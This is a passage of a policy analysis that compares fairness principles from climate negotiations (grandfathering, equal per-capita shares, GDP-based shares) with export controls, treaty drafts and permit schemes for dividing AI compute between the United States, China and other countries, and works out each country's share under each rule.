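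In *What is fair?*, Brick and Visser (2015) tried the same idea with real money. The fullest account is in Brick's thesis, *Behavioural Economic Applications to Climate Change Mitigation and Adaptation* (2014). The participants were 255 students and 70 people who worked mostly in climate research and policy. They played in groups of five, with one person each from the United States, the European Union, China, India and South Africa. The American and European players started with 70 units of money each, the Chinese player with 50, the Indian with 25 and the South African with 15.

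Each player chose one of four rules, which set how much that player paid into a common fund. If the fund reached 77 units, the experimenters multiplied it by 1.5 and divided it equally among the five players. If it fell short, players lost their payments. Those representing a rich region also lost a quarter of their remaining money, and those representing a poorer one lost half.

In one round, players represented their own country. In another, they chose a rule before learning which country they would represent.

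| Rule | Cost to US player | Americans choosing it: own country → unknown country | Cost to Chinese player | Chinese choosing it: own country → unknown country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per head | 35 | 23% → 34% | 25 | 23% → 40% |
| Equal percentage cuts | 25 | 38% → 23% | 27 | 22% → 28% |
| Payment for past emissions | 31 | 12% → 28% | 15 | 52% → 22% |
| Payment for future emissions | 20 | 26% → 15% | 34 | 3% → 11% |

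When participants represented their own countries, 64 per cent of Americans chose one of the two rules that were cheapest for the United States, and 75 per cent of Chinese participants chose one of the two cheapest for China. When participants did not know which country they represented, the Americans' and Chinese participants' choices were much more alike, and the share of groups that reached the target rose from 37 to 57 per cent.

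No rule came close to a majority among players who did not know their country. Across all five nationalities, 33 per cent of them chose equal emissions per head, 29 per cent equal percentage cuts, 24 per cent payment for past emissions and 14 per cent payment for future emissions. Equal percentage cuts, which amount to grandfathering, were slightly more popular than in the own-country round, where they got 25 per cent. Many players with no national stake in grandfathering therefore still chose it, although most philosophers reject it.

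The second round also probably did not measure fairness alone. Brick points out that players who feared being assigned to China or India could protect themselves by choosing a rule that cost those countries little. Every rule cost the South African player one or two units, so Brick expected South Africans to choose based on fairness in both rounds and change their choices little. But the share choosing equal percentage cuts rose from 15 to 31 per cent. Something other than national interest must have influenced those players, and it may have influenced the Americans and Chinese too.

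European and Indian participants did not follow the self-interest pattern. When they represented the EU, 61 per cent of Europeans chose one of the two rules under which it lost most, and the figure hardly changed when they did not know their country. Indians divided almost evenly between the four rules, although India would have lost nothing under one and 8 of its 25 units under another. Most of the Indians were economics students, who might have been expected to notice the difference. Unlike negotiators, who answer to governments, the participants were volunteers playing for modest sums. Students earned about $40 on average and the others about $117.

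### How people in climate policy see the negotiating parties

In 2004, Lange, Löschel and colleagues emailed a survey to 1,695 people involved in climate policy, and 230 took part. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations* reports what respondents thought the major parties wanted, although the survey is often cited as evidence that negotiators favour rules that suit their own side. A companion paper covers the respondents' own views and, according to Brick, found that people from richer countries were less in favour of making polluters or wealthy countries pay.

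About 61 per cent of respondents thought the United States strongly favoured equal percentage cuts, and 36 per cent thought it strongly favoured equal emissions per head. For the developing countries' bloc, the figures were 29 and 60 per cent, and 79 per cent expected the bloc to want exemptions for poor countries. Lange and colleagues compared these answers with estimates of what each rule would cost in 2020 and found that respondents mostly thought parties favoured the rules that would cost them less.

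Perceived support for a rule did not always match self-interest. Payment according to income was the cheapest rule for the United States on the paper's estimates, which assumed fast growth in developing economies, yet only 30 per cent of respondents thought the country strongly supported it. Respondents may have been thinking of costs at the time, or of what American officials had said. Apart from equal emissions per head, the rules also differed little in their cost to the United States, so self-interest did not clearly predict which of them it would back.

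Respondents judged their own side more kindly than others did. Among EU respondents, 97 per cent thought material self-interest was important to the developing countries' choice of rule, compared with 75 per cent of respondents from developing countries. For the EU's position, the figures were 52 per cent among EU respondents and 71 per cent among those from developing countries. If negotiators think this way, each side will tend to see the other's appeals to fairness as tactics and expect its own to be accepted as sincere.

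Lange and colleagues also show mathematically that a self-interested party may support a rule that would give it less if fully applied. Suppose bargaining strength alone would split a gain 30–60–10 among three countries, while a fairness rule would split it 25–25–50. The first country would lose 5 points if the rule were fully applied. But if the rule only slightly influences the talks, nearly all the pressure falls on the second country, and the first gains slightly. The EU's perceived support for exempting poor countries may have worked this way, because exemptions would have cost the United States and Russia much more. So a party's support for a rule that would leave it worse off doesn't prove that it cares about fairness. In the model, this tactic requires at least three parties, because in two-party talks each does best by backing whichever rule gives it the larger share.

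### When players accept a larger burden

If parties used principles only to justify their own interests, appeals to principle should have little effect on the other side. Banuri, Nguyen and Sergenti (2025), in *Climate Change Negotiations Under the Shadow of History*, tested a similar idea. Participants first earned money from a task, without knowing that their work also produced emissions. The experimenters randomly made some of them "rich", with more to gain from the work. Groups then negotiated by chat over payments to reduce the risk of a disaster that would cost everyone money. Some groups learned that their earlier work had caused the risk, while others faced the same risk without an explanation.

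When players knew the history, the rich paid more and the poor paid less, while the total paid stayed about the same. The messages also became more hostile. An argument from historical responsibility therefore changed the division even though nobody could enforce it and the rich had not known they were doing harm. Such ignorance is a common excuse for early industrial emissions. But these players had become rich by chance about an hour earlier, and they might have resisted more if they had thought of their wealth as their country's achievement.

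*Climate Negotiations in the Lab* reports an experiment in which players whose contributions cost them different amounts voted on how much each should contribute. A proposal needed everyone's support. The groups mostly chose contributions that cost each player the same, even though this reduced the group's total earnings. For example, suppose two players must supply 12 units, at a cost of 1 per unit for the first player and 3 for the second. The total cost is lowest, at 12, if the first player supplies everything. To equalize their costs, the first supplies 9 units and the second 3, so each pays 9 and the total is 18. Groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that never voted, so requiring unanimity was risky.

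### Support for rules judged one at a time

The largest survey on these rules covered 40,680 people in 20 countries in 2021. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports its results on how to divide a global carbon budget. Excluding indifferent respondents, 87 per cent of Americans and 96 per cent of Chinese respondents supported shares in proportion to population, although the question was worded differently in the United States. Support for giving past emitters less was 68 per cent in the United States and 92 per cent in China. Shares in proportion to current emissions were the least popular rule, with 54 per cent support across the high-income countries that were asked about them.

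In China, however, 86 per cent supported shares based on current emissions. Many Chinese respondents must therefore have endorsed both grandfathering and a penalty for past emitters, two rules that would divide the budget very differently. The survey is good evidence that few people find equal shares per head outrageous. But because respondents rated each rule separately and never had to choose between them, it is weak evidence of what they would choose in a negotiation.

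Support was also lower when respondents were told who would pay. In high-income countries, a global carbon tax that gave everyone in the world the same cash payment was 28 percentage points less popular than a global carbon budget. The tax would move money between countries much as equal emission rights per person would. But respondents were told how much the tax would add to their expenses, and they were not told how countries would divide the budget.

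In 2023 Fabre and colleagues asked 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain about a worldwide emissions limit with equal emission rights per person, and explained that the typical person in the respondent's country would lose money. Support was still 54 per cent in the United States and 76 per cent in the four European countries. American support was about the same when the researchers offered a petition and said they would send the results to the president's office. It also held up in a test that let people express support without revealing their individual answer.

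Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, again found that majorities in every country surveyed supported nearly all the global policies tested, including some that would cost respondents money. Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Climate Change*, found that support for climate policies depended on how people expected a policy to affect their own household and the poor, and on whether they thought it would cut emissions.

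These results show that many people will accept a rule that costs their country money if the alternative is no scheme at all, which rules out the simple version of the self-interest hypothesis, in which people reject any such rule. The evidence fits a weaker version better, because when several rules are on offer, as they usually are for negotiators, Americans and Chinese people lean towards the ones that cost their own country less.

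### From shared costs to strategic advantage

These studies asked who should pay for a benefit that everyone would share. None asked Americans or Chinese people how to divide limits on AI. When everyone shares the benefit, another country's effort is always welcome. In Brick's game, if the Chinese player pays in 10 units and the group reaches its target, every player gets 3 back. This leaves the Chinese player 7 units worse off and the American 3 units better off. Both might accept that if they care about their own totals. If they care about who is ahead, the payment looks foolish because it puts the Chinese player 10 units behind the American.

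A compute ceiling would involve both motives, because each side would benefit if the other's restraint made a catastrophe less likely but would also worry about the balance between them. Someone who would pay $20 a month towards a fair climate treaty might refuse a chip allocation that cost them nothing but gave a rival the larger share. The American majority for equal emission rights is therefore a poor guide to how Americans would react to a rule that gave China more than four times their country's compute.

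Public opinion also has only an indirect influence on such decisions. A small number of officials negotiate arms limits, often using secret intelligence about the other side, and the climate specialists whom Lange and colleagues surveyed do different work. In 2023, 54 per cent of Americans supported a costly global climate scheme, but their government left the Paris Agreement less than three years later. US voters could still influence the outcome if a treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

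Researchers could adapt Carlsson and colleagues' method to compute by showing respondents a rival country's allowance next to their own country's. Asking respondents to choose between 50 per cent of a small total and 40 per cent of a much larger one would show how much compute they would give up for parity.

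## Compute quotas and treaty drafts written so far

The American government has written two sets of numerical rules for how many AI chips other countries may buy. It withdrew the first, the AI Diffusion Framework, before companies had to comply. The second lets China buy one type of chip in proportion to American purchases. Published treaty drafts would restrict AI worldwide but set no national shares, so in practice they would let each country keep the chips it has. Proposals for tradable permits divide compute between companies and mostly leave open which countries would receive the proceeds.

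### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published the framework in January 2025, in its last week in office. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier.

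Each middle-tier country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents in total between 2025 and 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double this cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it. A company from a middle-tier country that met strict security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 over two years.

The basic cap was the same for every middle-tier country, which amounted to equal national shares within that tier. Philosophers criticize equal national shares of emissions for ignoring population, and the cap had the same weakness. India's allowance came to one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 people, while Malta's came to one for every 11 people.

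The large American cloud companies faced percentage limits instead. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of the assumptions behind American AI policy, they had to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States and at least 75 per cent in top-tier countries, including the United States. They could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could place up to 250,000 outside the top tier, with at most 70,000 in India. Four companies of that size could together have put 280,000 in India, more than five times the national cap.

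A middle-tier country's total therefore depended mainly on whether American companies chose to build there. Rhodium Group infers that the framework was meant to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries, and to tie other countries to American suppliers before China could offer an alternative. None of the climate rules gives a country more for being an ally.

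The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply. It said the framework burdened companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. It then negotiated with governments one at a time. The United Arab Emirates reportedly got a limit of 500,000 advanced chips a year. The framework's basic cap would have allowed a tenth of that number over three years.

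In a letter that June, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected to limits based on the number of chips. If next year's chip does the work of two of this year's, a limit of 500,000 chips permits twice as much compute under the same agreement. The committee wanted to limit total computing power instead. In a summary of its plan, it also called for percentage caps much like those the administration had just dropped, with no more than 49 per cent of advanced American compute overseas and no more than 10 per cent in countries that are not treaty allies.

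### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy until then. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so each one counts as about one H100-equivalent.

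The Commerce Department's rule, which followed in January 2026, lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. AI Frontiers estimates that this could permit as many as 2 million chips, roughly the number Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. Press reports in early 2026 mentioned a further limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese customer, which would mean at least 27 customers were needed to buy 2 million.

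Deliveries started far below these numbers. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of chips for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the chips to be imported.

The rule divides sales of a single product two to one, regardless of what either country already owns. American companies now mostly buy newer chips that China is not allowed to buy, so China's share of all new compute would be much smaller than a third. China's limit also depends on American demand for an ageing product. If American companies buy another 100,000 H200s, China may buy another 50,000, but if American purchases stop, China's limit stops rising. The rule seems meant more to sell an older product without leaving American customers short than to settle how much compute China should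 have.

### Preserving the ratio

Before 2022, American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in key technologies. The Biden administration then sought as large a lead as possible. In AI Frontiers, Phillips-Robins and Tan propose choosing a ratio of total American to total Chinese compute and allowing only as many sales as will preserve it. They estimate that the current ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggest a target of 8 or 9 to 1.

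In August 2025 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had asked the Commerce Department to hold China's total to 10 per cent of America's, counting both imported chips and those China makes itself (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). If U is the American stock, r the target ratio and D the stock that China has from its own factories and earlier purchases, the exports still allowed are

M = U / r − D

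Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents, China has 700,000, and the target ratio is 10 to 1. American companies may then sell China 300,000 more. If the American stock doubles, China's limit rises from 1 million to 2 million.

This is grandfathering by ratio, because each country keeps roughly its current share of the joint total, although the total can grow without limit. Moolenaar also wanted the gap between the two countries to keep widening, and under a fixed ratio it does widen in absolute terms as the total grows. At 10 to 1, the gap is 9 million chips when the United States has 10 million, and 18 million when it has 20 million.

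In April 2026 Moolenaar introduced a stricter version in the U.S. Congress, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026). Officials would normally refuse an export licence if it would bring the AI hardware of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and other listed countries above 5 per cent of the American amount. The count for these countries includes chips their companies rent abroad, while the American count includes only chips physically in the United States. If Phillips-Robins and Tan's estimate is right, China alone already has 8 to 11 per cent, so officials would refuse almost all licences from the start. The bill goes beyond grandfathering because it would push China's share below its present level.

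| Rule or proposal | Chinese compute for every 100 units of American | China's share of the two countries' total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule (H200 sales only) | 50 | 33% |
| AI Frontiers, 8 or 9 to 1 | 11 to 12.5 | 10 to 11% |
| Moolenaar's letter, 2025 | 10 | 9% |
| Moolenaar's bill, 2026 (all listed adversaries) | 5 | 5% |

Ratio rules are very sensitive to counting errors. The Trump administration estimated that the Chinese company Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If each chip has three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, the estimates differ by 450,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of China's limit of one million in the example. Phillips-Robins and Tan add that a chip sold on the basis of a bad estimate keeps running for years.

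Phillips-Robins and Tan also argue for these ratios differently from the philosophers who defend grandfathering. They want the United States to keep an advantage while its companies earn money in China, and do not claim that it is entitled to nine-tenths of the compute. A Chinese negotiator could reject the starting ratio on the grounds that American export controls helped produce it. An export rule also cannot enforce the ratio if Chinese factories expand, because once D exceeds U / r, American companies have to stop selling but China keeps all the compute it has.

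### Treaty drafts and their thresholds

The treaty drafted in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would limit the compute used to develop each AI system, not the world's total compute. It would prohibit systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and require regulation of those above 10²¹. Countries would meet every year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects them to lower as better algorithms make smaller systems more capable. Under Article V, governments would report how much advanced hardware they have in large concentrations, and where, but no article limits the amount.

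In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a much longer draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and give written consent. Smaller runs would need no permission.

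Scher and colleagues would require any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. They chose 16 to limit how much computing someone could do unobserved. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The limit applies to each unmonitored cluster. A country could have any number of monitored chips, and companies would still own them.

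Under Article VI, an executive council could limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, leaving room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. This is the only provision in the articles on chips and production that concerns the total number of chips. The article does not specify who may buy them. Chip sales would normally be allowed between member countries but not to non-members.

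The council's first members would be the United States and China, and they could add others. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. The two governments would therefore have equal voting power, regardless of how many chips each has.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same 16-chip rule but distributes power more widely. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority. Every country also has one vote in a general conference. Member countries fund the agency on a scale adapted from the UN's, so richer countries pay more. The draft therefore bases votes on equality between states and contributions on ability to pay, but has no stated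 rule for dividing chips. The council could order a country to give up hardware only as a penalty for breaking the treaty.

### What happens to existing chips when a treaty sets no shares

Such a treaty would let every country keep the compute it had on the day the treaty took effect. This is grandfathering with the start date as the baseline, and it creates the usual incentive to stockpile chips beforehand.

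Each country's later share depends on how the council uses its power over production. If it sets no limit, each country can buy what it can afford and there is nothing to divide. If it sets a tight limit and lets the market allocate the chips, the price rises and they go to whoever pays most. As old chips wore out, shares would then depend less on past holdings and more on purchasing power, which is closer to GDP-based allocation. But two governments could sign the draft with different expectations, because its wording about replacing ageing chips could also support a rule that each country may replace its own, which would make the initial shares permanent.

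The draft is more restrictive about chipmaking equipment. Article VI would require the council's consensus for its sale, even within a single member country. The United States could therefore keep blocking advanced machines for Chinese factories, and China could block new machines for factories in Arizona. If neither gave way, the distribution of manufacturing capacity, which favours the United States and its partners, would stay roughly as it is.

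The two drafts also treat existing AI models differently. Miotti would prohibit possessing or using systems above the threshold, so companies would have to shut down their largest models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. They would let these models keep running, partly because anyone can copy a model whose developer has released it, and would prohibit only large amounts of further training on them. Under their draft, a country that was ahead when the treaty began would keep its models as well as its chips.

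Drafters leave out national shares because they aim to prevent dangerous training. If inspectors can see what every large cluster is doing, a country with more chips gets more AI services but no added ability to train dangerous models. This reasoning applies only while the treaty is in force. If the treaty collapsed, country A with 800,000 chips could train new models four times as fast as country B with 200,000. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place would let a country that broke the agreement move quickly, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to deter it.

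The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is cited as a precedent for limits low enough to make governments scrap warships, but it also divided a total between countries. It gave the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, based largely on the fleets they already had. This is the clearest case of great powers agreeing to divide a source of military strength by grandfathering. Japan had asked for a larger share, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

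*Plan A*, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, comes closer to parity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones to data centres that both can inspect. They set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it at the same rate for both.

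Countries with the same limit on AI capability can still have very unequal economies. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. After ten years, the American economy has grown about nine times as much as the Chinese (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), enough to threaten China. The scenario therefore confines AI-driven industry to monitored zones and caps the production of compute and robots.

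### Auctioned permits

In the scenario, governments auction permits to build compute and robots, and companies can then trade the permits. In the passages quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the state pays the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The paper treats this as a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income, and points out that companies would find it harder to evade than an ordinary tax because they have to pay before they build.

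In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), Christoph proposes permits for large training runs only. A regulator would cap the compute available for such runs in a given period, and developers would need tradable permits for the compute they use. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and safer developers would need fewer permits for the same run. For example, a run of 100 units might take 80 permits for a careful developer and 150 for a careless one.

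If the number of permits is fixed, these ratings affect the total amount of compute allowed as well as how it is divided. A million permits would cover 1.25 million units of compute if every developer had the better rating, and about 670,000 if all had the worse one. A country's share would therefore depend partly on evaluators' judgements, and rival governments would want to know who employed the evaluators. Christoph suggests that countries could recognise each other's audits, which would require a good deal of trust between the United States and China.

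With an auction, nobody has to decide how many permits each country gets, but someone still has to decide who gets the money. Suppose countries A and B auction a million permits together. Companies in A want 700,000 and will pay up to $30,000 per permit. Companies in B want 600,000 and will pay up to $20,000. The price settles at $20,000, A's companies get 700,000 permits, B's get the remaining 300,000, and the auction raises $20 billion.

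| How the revenue is split | Net result for A | Net result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Past holdings (80:20) | +$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| Equal national shares (50:50) | −$4 billion | +$4 billion |
| Population (20:80) | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |

The chips end up in the same places in every row, and only the payments differ. Each row matches what would happen if governments gave out the permits free by the same rule and let companies trade. Under equal per-capita allocation, for instance, A would receive 200,000 permits and buy 500,000 from B for $10 billion. With an auction, governments still have to choose between past holdings, equality and population, but to divide the revenue instead of the permits.

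The equivalence fails if governments care who has the chips. B's government might refuse to let its companies sell permits to a rival at any commercial price, or might subsidise their bids so that A gets fewer. A's government could do the same, and the permits would then go to the companies whose government was willing to spend more. Negotiators could prevent this by limiting how many permits one country's companies may hold, but that limit would be a national quota.

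The H200 deal also requires a payment for access, but only the American side receives money. Chinese companies pay for the chips, and the American government takes a quarter of the price in return for allowing the sale.

### Free allowances based on efficiency

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a scheme to reduce AI's electricity use and help smaller companies. It covers inference (running finished models for users) but not training. Companies would get free allowances, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would move abroad if they had to pay. This reason would mostly disappear under a worldwide agreement, since companies would have few places left to move to.

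They distinguish their method from grandfathering. They also reject equal shares, because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn many of them away if it got the same allowance as a start-up. Instead, company i would receive

aᵢ = oᵢ × β × fᵢ

where oᵢ is the number of operations it performs, β is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and fᵢ is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company performing 100 operations with a benchmark of 1 gets 100 units of power. If it needs only 0.8 units per operation, it can perform 125 operations or sell the 20 units it doesn't need. If it needs 1.25, its allowance covers only 80.

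The formula does not fix a total. If every company doubles its output, the allowances double too, unless the regulator halves the benchmark. A treaty with a fixed ceiling would have to keep adjusting β so that the allowances added up to it. But β is the same for everyone, so it drops out of each company's share:

aᵢ / (a₁ + … + aₙ) = oᵢfᵢ / (o₁f₁ + … + oₙfₙ)

With equal adjustments, a country's companies would together receive a share of the allowances equal to their share of current operations. This is grandfathering with a baseline that keeps changing. It would favour the country with the most users today, and each company could increase its next allowance by computing more now. Efficiency would affect only how much a company could do with its allowance. That would hurt Chinese companies if export controls left them with chips that need more power for the same work.

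Bornstein and Bedi also prove, in a simple model, that companies compute less when they have to hold permits. Each company weighs better performance against the cost of computing, and the permit price adds to that cost. In one version of the model, use is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the cost per operation, so a permit price that raises the cost from 1 to 4 halves use. The number of free allowances a company receives does not affect how much it computes, because using a permit means giving up the money from selling it. So in the model, as in the auction, the initial allocation only determines who gets paid.

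### Sharing benefits instead of chips

Several proposals offer countries with little compute benefits other than a quota. Miotti's Article VII commits governments to work in good faith on distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, but specifies no amount or formula. Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditing, evaluation and other safety work in countries that lack the capacity for it. In *Plan A*, other countries accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future wealth.

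These offers suit a country that could not fill a quota anyway, but they are easy to leave vague. In climate treaties, rich countries accepted a general duty to provide money and technology to poorer ones, then argued for decades about how much. A chip quota, by contrast, is a number that inspectors can check. In *Plan A*, the other countries have only a limited say in decisions, so they would have little power to insist that the offers be kept. Astral Codex Ten calls including these countries a nice gesture that the plan does not strictly need.

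A dividend for every citizen guarantees equal shares per head only among citizens who share a fund. In the auction example, A has 100 million people and B has 400 million. If each government keeps what its own companies pay, A can give each citizen $140 and B only $15. If the two governments pool the revenue and divide it by population, everyone gets $40.

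## What each rule would give the United States and China

If the United States and China divided a fixed amount of compute between them, the American share would range from 20 per cent under equal per-capita allocation to 94 per cent under grandfathering. When all countries share the total, the choice of rule still makes a large difference to the United States but matters much less to China, which gets between 5 and 20 per cent under every rule except equal national shares.

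### The figures

The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world would have about 8.23 billion people in 2025, including 347 million in the United States, 1,416 million in China and 1,464 million in India. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund estimated that year's world GDP at about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, including $30.6 trillion for the United States, $19.4 trillion for China and $4.1 trillion for India. At purchasing power parity, the world total is about $208 trillion. China's GDP rises to $41.0 trillion and India's to $17.7 trillion, while the American figure stays the same because the US dollar is the reference currency. These figures are for 2025 to match the most detailed chip counts, which are for the end of that year.

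Estimates of China's compute differ by a factor of three. Epoch AI counted clusters by location in May 2025 and found about three-quarters of their capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a fifth of the American level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead and gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, puts the American share at that time at about 75 per cent, so China had about a fifteenth of the American level. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The calculations below use 75 per cent for the United States and both 5 and 15 per cent for China.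 Even 15 per cent may be too low, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound.

The ceiling used here is 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world's stock at the end of 2025. This stock figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Google's 5 million made up about a quarter of the total. The stock has more than doubled since then, but the percentages would be the same under any ceiling.

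### Shares of a world total

Each share is the country's figure divided by the world's. Under equal per-capita allocation, for example, the American share is 347 / 8,230, or 4.2 per cent, which is about 0.8 million out of 20 million. Equal national shares divide the total equally among the 193 members of the United Nations. One row adds up to slightly more than 100 per cent because of rounding.

| Rule | United States | China | All other countries | US allowance (million H100-equivalents) | Chinese allowance (million H100-equivalents) |
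|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering, low estimate for China | 75% | 5% | 20% | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| Grandfathering, high estimate for China | 75% | 15% | 10% | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| GDP at market rates | 26% | 17% | 57% | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| GDP at purchasing power | 15% | 20% | 66% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Equal per-capita | 4% | 17% | 79% | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Equal national shares | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under every rule except grandfathering, the United States loses most of its share, and most of what it loses goes to countries other than China. Replacing grandfathering with equal per-capita shares cuts the US share by 71 percentage points. China gains 12 of those points if the low estimate of its holdings is correct, and only 2 if the high estimate is.

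On the high estimate, China's share hardly depends on the rule. Grandfathering gives it 15 per cent, and the population rule and both GDP rules give it 17 to 20 per cent. These shares are close because China has 17 per cent of the world's people, 17 per cent of its output at market rates and perhaps 15 per cent of its AI compute.

For the United States to keep all its present chips, the ceiling would have to be at least 2.9 times the existing world stock under a rule based on GDP at market rates, 5.1 times under GDP at purchasing power and 18 times under equal per-capita shares. Each factor is 75 divided by the American percentage under the rule. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes about three years, so a per-capita ceiling that took no chips from Americans would do little to restrain total world capacity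 until then.

### 100 units between the two countries alone

A treaty between only the United States and China would leave out the countries that gain most in the first table. The American share would then be the American figure divided by the sum of the American and Chinese figures.

| Rule | American share | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering, low estimate for China | 75 / (75 + 5) | 94 | 6 |
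| Grandfathering, high estimate for China | 75 / (75 + 15) | 83 | 17 |
| GDP at market rates | 30.6 / (30.6 + 19.4) | 61 | 39 |
| Equal national shares | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50 | 50 |
| GDP at purchasing power | 30.6 / (30.6 + 41.0) | 43 | 57 |
| Equal per-capita | 347 / (347 + 1,416) | 20 | 80 |

If compute is divided in proportion to GDP, which country gets more depends on how GDP is measured. The United States gets 61 units at market exchange rates and 43 at purchasing power parity, so a treaty using this rule would need to specify the measure.

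An equal share for every country is the worst rule for both the United States and China in a treaty with 193 parties, but it gives each of them half in a treaty between the two.

A ceiling equal to the two countries' current holdings would be 16 million H100-equivalents on the low estimate of China's holdings and 18 million on the high one. The United States, which holds 15 million, would keep 9.8 or 11.0 million under GDP at market rates, 8 or 9 million under parity, and 3.1 or 3.5 million under equal per-capita shares. A higher estimate of China's holdings gives the United States more compute under all three rules because it raises the joint ceiling without changing the percentages.

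### Contraction and convergence

If the weight on grandfathering falls in a straight line, the midpoint of contraction and convergence is the average of the grandfathered and equal per-capita shares. The American share of the world total would then be (75 + 4.2) / 2, or about 40 per cent. Where the table gives two figures, the first uses the low estimate of China's holdings and the second uses the high one.

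| Stage | World total: United States | World total: China | 100 units for the two: United States | 100 units for the two: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 5% or 15% | 94 or 83 | 6 or 17 |
| Midpoint | 40% | 11% or 16% | 57 or 52 | 43 or 48 |
| End | 4% | 17% | 20 | 80 |

In a treaty between the two countries, the schedule would give them nearly equal shares at its midpoint. If it ran for ten years, China would overtake the United States shortly after year five on the high estimate and shortly before year six on the low one.

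A worldwide treaty delays this considerably. At its midpoint the United States has 40 per cent of the total and China has 11 or 16, so the American allowance is still two and a half to three and a half times the Chinese one. China draws level only after more than eight of the ten years, because the American share starts so high that half of it is still larger than China's final share. A government that mainly cared about its position relative to the other would therefore want to know who else was joining before it agreed to a date.

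The early years would also be harder for the United States than the gradual schedule suggests. Under a constant world ceiling of 20 million H100-equivalents, its allowance would fall by about 1.4 million a year. Normal wear would cover this if chips of every age were equally common, but most are very new. If the stock has multiplied by 2.6 each year and chips last five years, only about 1 per cent of them would wear out in the first year, 4 per cent in the second and 9 per cent in the third. Over those three years, the United States would lose about 2.1 million H100-equivalents to wear, while its allowance fell by 4.2 million. Even if Americans bought no new chips, they would have to switch off or sell about 2 million that still worked. In the fourth year, nearly a quarter of the original stock would wear out, which would be enough to catch up with the falling allowance.

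### How the baseline year changes grandfathered shares

Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the stock two years ago was 9 per cent of today's. At the latest rate of 2.6-fold a year, it was 15 per cent. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

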